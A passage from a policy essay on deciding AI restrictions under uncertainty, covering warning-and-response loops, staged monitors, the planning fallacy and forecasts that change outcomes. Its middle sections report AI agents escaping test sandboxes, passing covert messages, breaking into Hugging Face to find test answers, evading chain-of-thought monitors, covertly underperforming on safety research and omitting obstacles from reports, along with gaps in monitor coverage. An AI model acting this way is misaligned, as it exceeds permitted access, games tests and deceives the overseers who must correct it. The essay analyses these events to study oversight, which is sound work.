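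Decisions about restrictions depend on how much the restrictions cost and whether tests can reveal the harm before wide use. Researchers could estimate the costs by comparing companies just above and just below the size at which a rule applies, though some companies might stay small to avoid the rule. They could also check how many of the serious problems found after a model's release had appeared in earlier tests. If most had, waiting for test results would be worth more.

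Judging whether a halt is worthwhile requires harder estimates of how much danger each year of delay would remove, whether other countries would stop too, and how soon AI would otherwise lengthen lives. Small delays could provide some evidence about how much danger a delay removes. For example, when a company gives defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, somebody could count how many serious flaws the defenders fix before attackers get a similar model. That would show how much a few months help in computer security, but not whether ten years would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

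## Whether warnings arrive in time and change the plan

A government that lacks these estimates may decide to watch AI closely and tighten its rules when it sees danger coming. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on this kind of correction, and so does anyone who delays a costly measure to keep a choice open. Five things then have to happen before the harm does:

1. Something reveals a danger, such as an AI system escaping the computers it is supposed to stay on.
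2. Somebody detects it.
3. Somebody understands what it means.
4. Somebody with authority decides what to do.
5. The plan changes, for example because staff stop the work or regulators enforce a new rule.

A delay at any step uses up some of the warning time. A company that detects a problem within a minute gains little if its managers take two months to understand it.

### What a monitor is worth

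Suppose the invented government adds monitoring to Wait. Staff test new AI systems and collect reports from companies, and the government switches to Build if they see danger coming. The monitoring lowers the plan's score by 3 points in every future. In the slow future, the plan scores 97 (Wait's 100 minus 3). In the steady future, the government has time to switch, so the plan scores 72 (Build's 75 minus 3). In the fast, dangerous future, the plan scores 37 (Build's 40 minus 3) if the warning comes in time and −3 if it doesn't.

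If the three futures have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the warning comes in time with probability q, then

expected value = 0.5 × 97 + 0.3 × 72 + 0.2 × (37q − 3(1 − q)) = 69.5 + 8q

Building capacity now has an expected value of 73, so waiting with a monitor is better only if q is above about 44%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the chance of the fast future, with the chance of the steady future held at 30%.

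| Chance of the fast future | Chance of a timely warning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 10% | None, since waiting is better anyway |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 91% |
| 50% | Even a certain warning only makes the plans equal |

The more an official worries about fast AI, the more reliable the warning has to be. All five steps must also happen in time. If each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the whole chain has a 59% chance. If each has an 80% chance, that falls to 33%.

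The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the monitor has a one-in-five chance of wrongly sending the government to Build in the slow future, the required chance of a timely warning rises from 44% to about 63%. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible. The causes seem to have been a router installation, a software bug and a problem with network capacity. A government that shut down AI systems whenever a senior official was suspicious would have shut them down needlessly.

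### From the first sign to the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of the five steps. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

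| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent that should have been working alone left a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using such messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | After the agents caused an outage, security staff began closing the routes they knew about |
| July 8 | The agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet |
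| July 11–13 | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI detected the first sign within about two weeks but took almost eight more weeks to understand it. The leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the agents' messages or didn't realise how much they mattered, although colleagues had seen some of this activity in late May. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood, so a government that wants faster warnings from AI companies might gain as much from rules on who must tell whom as from better detection.

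OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because by then OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. Whether a warning comes in time also depends on who has to act on it. A day would have been plenty of time for a company to stop its own test, but too little for a legislature to act.

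### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. A second reason for the delay was a warning from early, pre-release tests, which suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability.

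OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitor pages the responsible staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule speeds up the fourth step because staff who are unsure are expected to pause the activity instead of discussing it at length.

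OpenAI was willing to spend a noticeable amount on a warning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI's monitor works in stages, and an invented example shows why. Suppose agents carry out a million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous sessions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 10,000 alerts a day, and only about one in a thousand would be real. If a slower and more expensive check with the same error rates then examined each alert, about 109 would remain, nine of them real, and a team could investigate those. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but an AI system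 that was good at hiding its intentions might evade both.

### Incidents that surfaced late

Other developers, including Google, had similar problems during tests. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests going back to April. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) covered unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic found a fourth case of its model accessing outside systems without permission.

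Sometimes the warning came from outside the developer. OpenAI learned of one incident on July 29 from Irregular, a company that tests its models. A mistake in Irregular's set-up had given the models internet access, and one of them attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise.

AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June, but the developer did not learn of it until August, and the government, which is responsible for the portal, did not hear until September. If the agents had been causing ongoing damage, officials could not have begun to limit it until then.

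By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many reports don't necessarily mean many dangerous events, but somebody has to sort them. The public sees only a few. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the allegations and that 80 losses of control don't mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and argues that every large developer faces these risks (Inc. Russia).

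### The September pause and the shelved model

The next response to a warning came much faster. On September 20, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If so, the run continued well past the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allows for its most severe alerts, though OpenAI may not have classified this alert as one of those.

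OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Training resumed on October 1.

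OpenAI announced this only on October 23 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so most outsiders had no chance to question the decision before OpenAI acted on it. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

OpenAI also stopped a release after a different kind of warning. In late September, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model didn't meet safety standards. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and gave this as an example of taking more time to meet those standards. All five steps happened before the public could use the model. This is better evidence for the loop than the July attack, because OpenAI gave up a flagship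 product without waiting for it to harm customers.

### What has happened since October

The stricter security has lasted. In November OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach was to train its leading models with no live internet access, and that it now monitored them in most settings inside and outside the company. It is less clear whether the warnings slowed the development of more capable models for long.

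In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying ChatGPT users and developers at half the price of its predecessor. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules for the Critical level call for halting further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI had developed such safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and kept them for Terra. A capability level that had helped justify a pause in August therefore didn't prevent OpenAI from selling a model cheaply to a large market less than three months later. The policy should work this way if the safeguards are good, but if they aren't, OpenAI has become used to a warning that still signals real danger.

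OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a more capable public model by about two months at most. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with the new model. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It is OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI disclosed all of this and strengthened its safeguards before the release.

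### Measures that stop working

A monitor is useful only while it can measure what it is meant to track. In May 2026, just after Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In the earlier example, 16 hours was the warning level and AI became dangerous at 160. A government using METR's measure could have seen that AI had reached the warning level, but not whether the true figure was 17 hours or 100.

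This matters less to a government that begins its whole response when the horizon reaches 16 hours, because it needs no further measurement. But a government that wants confirmation at 40 hours before it spends much money has to wait for harder tests. If the horizon doubles every four months and those tests take six months to prepare, nearly half of the 13.3 months of warning will have passed before it gets the results.

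Other tests have reached the same limit. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU exam questions when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% that human experts achieve, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. It is now hard to tell from the scores which model is better or how fast AI is improving. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to follow many indicators and update them often, because annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

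Monitoring an AI system can also become less effective as the system improves. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, although he accepts that it can still catch particular escape attempts. OpenAI's researchers had already noticed GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research, which the company's monitors mostly did not flag (*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

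Incomplete coverage also limits monitoring. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If dangerous behaviour were spread evenly across all of these agents' activity, even a perfect monitor would miss about 6% to 25% of that behaviour.

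### Warnings that don't change the plan

A clear warning won't change the plan if the people in charge have already given up the action it was supposed to trigger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An earlier version had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, which Mengesha regards as a relaxation of commitments.

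A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while a careless rival continues, the rival may end up with the most capable systems. But leading developers are often only months apart, so the company may seldom have a large enough lead when it needs to pause. The new condition also requires somebody to judge, during a crisis, how far behind the competitors are.

OpenAI's record shows that a company may pause anyway. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and cites its August pause as an example of keeping that promise. But OpenAI itself decided when the risk was unacceptable and when it had done enough to resume, so a government that relies on such decisions relies more on the company's judgement than on a commitment.

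Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations, mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years and spread quickly among consumers, yet no single capability milestone has changed government policy dramatically. They give three reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute a threshold's importance when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They therefore warn against indicators that automatically trigger a particular response.

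The same report recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a government can promise to review its plan without promising what it will do. But a review can take months. One compromise, suggested by OpenAI's 30-minute rule, is for the government to set a deadline for the review and prepare a modest measure that takes effect if officials haven't decided by then. For example, stricter security rules for the most capable models might apply after 60 days unless ministers decided otherwise.

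Governments may respond more to incidents than to test scores. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect strict measures to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Representative Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass it this year, according to *OpenAI tightens controls* on his office's website. California's lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The suit may force OpenAI to change how it tests models, but the court has not yet ruled.

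In the meantime the danger may be growing. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he made it while arguing for slower development. If he is right, the danger begins between March and September 2027. A government that needs 12 months to respond would have had to start in September 2026 to be ready by September 2027.

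### Working loops or small harms?

On a more encouraging reading of 2026, companies learned from their mistakes, as Wildavsky would have hoped. OpenAI took about ten weeks to get from the first message in May to the alert that uncovered the July attack, but it detected the September escape within minutes, if California's account is accurate. It also paused training twice, accepted large costs and cancelled a release. The July test lacked many of the safeguards that protect customers. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The attack may therefore make released models seem more dangerous than they are.

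A sceptic can reply that the July warning came after the harm. The agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face about six days before the alert at OpenAI. Hugging Face found that they had accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more damage in those six days. OpenAI had time to learn because its agents were looking for test answers, not because it responded quickly.

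Both readings are partly right. The record is good evidence that a company can now correct a failure when the company can stop it without outside help and everybody survives. It is much weaker evidence about a system that hides its aims, or about harm that would be complete within a few days. It also can't show how likely a timely warning is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed.

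The invented government could estimate the chance of a timely warning separately for the two kinds of danger. Suppose it puts that chance at 70% if the fast future brings failures that a company can detect and stop, and at 20% if it brings hidden or very rapid harm. Waiting with a monitor would then be better than Build only if the first kind made up at least about 48% of the danger. Someone who expects AI disasters to resemble the incidents of 2026 should therefore be willing to wait, while someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fears should not, even if they agree on how fast AI is advancing.

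Better reporting rules could raise both percentages. Mengesha points to international health regulations, which require countries to report certain signs of disease within fixed times, and to the nuclear industry's standard scale for classifying incidents, which helps people in different organisations understand a report quickly. Similar rules for AI might have removed most of the delay between the developer learning of the Medicare incident and the government hearing about it, though they would not have led to its discovery any sooner.

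Governments could also test this process of detection and response before they rely on it. Inspectors could stage a harmless simulated escape inside a company without telling the staff on duty, then measure how long the staff take to detect it, understand it and stop the work. The simulation would have to differ from the July attack, since OpenAI has already rebuilt its defences in response to that attack.

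## How optimism and pessimism affect plans and outcomes

A staged escape would also let the government measure how long a response takes. People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. In the Hurwicz rule, optimism is a weight that the planner chooses, but it can also be a mistake the planner doesn't notice, or an attitude that helps or hinders the work. Once a planner publishes a forecast, hopeful or alarming, other people may act on it and change what happens.

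### How long people think their own work will take

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only about half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. This is a problem for anyone who plans for the worst, because a worst-case estimate should be clearly longer than the usual result.

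Kahneman and Tversky had named this error the planning fallacy. People commit it even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to think aloud while predicting, and 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might get in the way, and 1% were about past problems. The students tended to blame passing circumstances for their own past lateness, more than they did for a friend's. According to *Backward planning*, a later paper, researchers have since found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

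A fourth study tested a remedy on 123 students who had a computer assignment to complete.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and worked out what they implied for this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past removed the students' optimistic bias only when they also connected the past to the task in front of them. Even then, their individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students were now too pessimistic by about as much as others were too optimistic. Removing the bias would still help a government with fifty programmes, since its total budget would be about right, but a government with one AI agency would know only that it was no more likely to be late than early.

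The students who made more cautious predictions didn't finish significantly later than the others. This is some evidence that a planner can give up an optimistic timetable without working more slowly. Students did take longer when they had a later deadline, averaging 9.1 days with a two-week deadline and 4.3 days with a one-week deadline.

The thesis students took 64% longer than they had predicted. If the invented government's 12-month response to a rising time horizon also took 64% longer than planned, it would take nearly 20 months. The plan would then succeed only if the doubling time was above 5.9 months, instead of 3.6, so it would fail at a doubling time of four months, which had seemed slow enough.

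### What happens to large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that, by his count, 8.5% met their original estimates of cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) says that businesses misjudged their projects as readily as government agencies did. An AI company's plans therefore deserve as much suspicion as a government agency's.

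In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) examined 2,062 public projects from 104 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 24% for roads, 40% for railways and 85% for dams. Railways also attracted 34% fewer passengers than planners had forecast. The estimates did not improve over the 86 years of data. Part of the bias may come from selection, since governments approve the projects that look best on paper, and those are often the ones whose planners most underestimated costs or overestimated benefits. A cabinet that picks the AI plan with the highest score runs the same risk.

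Optimism about a plan's costs and benefits can change which plan looks best. Build costs the invented government 15 points in every future. If its cost ran over by 40%, as with railways, Build would be the best plan when the chance of the fast future was between about 22% and 47%, instead of between 11% and 58%. If its benefits also fell short by 34%, Build would never be the best plan. Using railway figures may be too harsh on Build, because benefit forecasts for roads and buildings were fairly accurate on average, and Brake might also do worse than expected. But a government that is pessimistic about AI and optimistic about its own preparations could easily choose the wrong plan.

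The economist Albert Hirschman defended this kind of optimism. He thought that planners who underestimate the difficulties start projects they would otherwise have avoided, and then find unexpected solutions and benefits. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark, for example, cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher. In 80% of the projects Flyvbjerg and Bester studied, though, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. They mostly measured benefits in the first year, so they may have missed later ones, but Hirschman's argument is still a weak reason to trust an optimistic budget.

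### Comparing a plan with past projects

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a remedy called reference class forecasting. Instead of trying to foresee specific problems, the planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result.

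The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places that have used it. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss extreme outcomes and that unfamiliar technologies have few precedents. It therefore can't predict when AGI will arrive. It is much better suited to the ordinary parts of AI policy, such as hiring testers, passing a law or building a secure data centre.

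Estimates of how long a government will take to act on AI depend on which past case is used for comparison. The European Union took 39 months to get its AI Act from proposal to entry into force. The British government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 and had turned it into a testing institute by that November. A government that needs new legal powers should expect a timeline closer to the EU's, while one that only needs a team of testers can hope for one like Britain's.

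Flyvbjerg also separates honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs to win approval. Comparing a plan with past projects helps correct honest optimism, but a dishonest planner can choose flattering comparisons, so somebody with no stake in the decision has to check them. An AI company that promises safeguards by a certain date could be honestly optimistic or deliberately misleading.

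### Imagining failure on purpose

If people seldom think about obstacles unprompted, a planner could prompt them to. In 1986, the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described defensive pessimists, who do this without prompting. They expect to do badly despite a good record, and work through what might go wrong. In Norem and Cantor's experiments, defensive pessimists did about as well as optimists, but did worse when the experimenters encouraged them by pointing to their good records. Norem and Stacie Spencer later ran a dart-throwing experiment in which defensive pessimists threw best after imagining mistakes and how to correct them, while optimists threw best after relaxing. Pessimism therefore seems to help people who are already anxious, and a manager who imposes it on a whole team may hinder the rest.

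Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting success from fantasising about it. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 women in a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost about 12 kilograms more over a year than those who didn't, but those with the most positive fantasies lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones. The sample is small, and the women who expected to succeed may have had good reasons to. Still, the results suggest that expecting success and fantasising about it can have opposite effects.

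Oettingen recommends "mental contrasting", in which a person imagines a wish coming true and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, this made people with good chances of success more committed and people with poor chances less committed, which saves the second group wasted effort. She often adds an if-then plan for the obstacle, an idea from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer. A minister might picture AI that speeds up medical research and stays under control, identify the lack of good tests for hidden aims in AI systems as the main obstacle, and decide what to do if there is still no good test by a set date.

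The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, is a group version. The leader tells the team to suppose that the plan has already failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn, and the team revises the plan. Members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked for them. If the invented government did this for Build, one person might write that AI companies had hired away its testers, and another that hospitals never received their money.

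Evidence for the pre-mortem is encouraging but thin. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for an influenza epidemic, and a pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its weaknesses did. Lower confidence is useful when people are overconfident, but this result doesn't show that they would have written a better plan. Klein has also claimed that imagining a failure as certain makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. The 1989 study behind this figure found that people gave more reasons, but nobody could check whether the reasons were right.

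Most of this research is on students or patients pursuing personal goals, so it may not apply to an AI policy, which may take a decade and have opponents who want it to fail. A government can still reasonably try a pre-mortem on weak evidence because it takes only an hour, but would need much better evidence to justify choosing ministers for their temperament.

### Forecasts that change what happens

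A public forecast can affect everybody's work, while a student's optimism about a thesis can affect only their own. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money.

Moore's law is the best-known case in technology of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the prediction became a target. In the 1990s the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its joint plans, so that equipment makers and chip designers could prepare for the same date. Moore said that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy",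 because companies know they will fall behind if they don't keep up with it. The forecast could not have produced this growth alone, because the doubling also had to be physically possible.

A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. In March 2020 epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow its spread. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died that year. People would probably have become more careful without an order, so the warning wasn't the only reason for the lower death toll. But the lower toll doesn't show that the prediction failed, as some critics claimed, because the estimate assumed no response and helped prompt one.

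Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because people react to it. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if a government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts. Suppose also that ministers act only if the public forecast is 20% or more. A forecast of 30% would lead them to act, lowering the true chance to 5%, while a forecast of 5% would leave it at 30%. If ministers responded gradually, so that each point in the forecast lowered the chance by half a point, a forecast of 20% would be accurate. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani analysed such cases in 1954 and showed that forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions. Publishing both conditional figures, 30% without action and 5% with it, is usually simpler.

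### Have forecasts sped up the AI race?

Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to draw money and talent into AI. "Optimistic" here means only that a forecast predicts fast progress in AI, so a warning that superintelligence will soon kill everyone could have the same effect.

There is some testimony that this has happened. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he took part in the decision he described. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a more direct example. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and he started an investment firm based on the same outlook.

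*AI 2027* has also been accused of encouraging racing. Some readers complained that its thriller-like account of Chinese espionage drew attention away from safety. In a footnote, the authors deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the scenario doesn't come true. The story also has two endings, and in the one where America keeps racing, AI kills nearly everyone. This answers the charge about the authors' intentions, but it doesn't show how readers reacted, since an official could remember the Chinese spies and forget the ending.

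The same group has tried to turn its warning into support for safeguards. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group was proposing a verified international slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, and Axios described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. The scenario may have contributed to that change, but officials had also watched AI improve for more than a year since it came out.

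AI Futures Project did not expect the public to react much to AI. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, it stood by a prediction that 4% of people would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even after AI systems had become advanced hackers. Only 1% had recently named climate change.

There are anecdotes for both effects but no good measurement of either. Researchers could study them by giving officials and investors different forecasts at random and asking what they would then fund. Companies also invest in AI because customers pay for it, which probably affects investment more than any scenario does. A warning probably does less to encourage racing if it includes a way for rivals to slow down together, since a reader who sees no such option may conclude that winning is the only protection.

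### Can stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI deceiving or killing people. Critics have therefore told the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, that writing about misalignment could cause it, because a model might imitate the villains it has read about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that this can happen in the right conditions. But it argues that such descriptions usually have to be very prominent in the training text to have this effect, and that later training in how to behave mostly removes it.

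Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more concerned. He said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was likely real. In one controlled experiment on fairly small models, extra training text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened but did not eliminate these effects.

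This is a reason for developers to choose training text carefully, and perhaps to add examples of good behaviour. It is a poor reason for planners to stop writing about disasters, because governments need descriptions of a danger to prepare for it, and developers can leave those documents out of training.

### Grading a forecast that people acted on

Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the new date. Little went wrong, even in some countries that had prepared much less, so sceptics concluded that the danger had been small. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had fixed. People still disagree about how large the danger was.

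A safe decade after a large programme to prepare for AI would be just as hard to interpret, because the better the preparations work, the less anyone learns from a safe outcome about whether they were necessary. Suppose one forecaster says that AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if nobody prepares, and another says 3%. The government prepares, which cuts the risk by five-sixths on either view, to 5% or 0.5%. If no disaster happens, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally credible should still give the alarmed one a 49% chance of being right. If the government had done nothing and no disaster had happened, that figure would have fallen to 42%.

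Planners can get better evidence from smaller events. They can count the attacks that new defences stopped, or compare similar organisations that did and didn't act on a warning. They should also record each forecast beforehand, including the conditions it depends on. Otherwise, after any quiet year, alarmed forecasters can claim that their warnings worked and sceptics can deny that there was any danger to prevent.

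### Hope and preparation in one mind or one organisation

Oettingen's work suggests that one person can both hope for the best and plan for the worst, as long as she thinks about the obstacles as well as the wish. Asking for a worst case isn't enough, because the thesis students' hopes seem to have shaped that estimate too. A past record is a better starting point than imagination.

An organisation can give these jobs to different people. In a fifth study, Buehler and colleagues had outsiders predict when the students in the computer study would finish. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The outsiders were about four times as likely to mention possible problems, but they predicted 8.5 days, which was too long. Neither group was clearly more accurate, but the average of the two predictions, 7.0 days, was close to the actual time. Separate roles may therefore work best when somebody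 combines the answers instead of assuming that the more pessimistic person is right.

Experiments on groups give mixed support for appointing a critic. David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that business students made better recommendations when some of them had to attack the proposal than when the group sought agreement. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. A government might therefore do better to include a sincere sceptic and a sincerely worried adviser in its planning team than to assign those roles to two officials who agree with each other.

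Separating roles is most useful when someone gains from a particular answer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. By the same reasoning, the executive who hopes to release a model shouldn't also estimate how dangerous it is or decide alone whether its emergency plan is ready. The people in these roles must still talk, or a warning may not reach anyone beyond those who first saw it, as partly happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.
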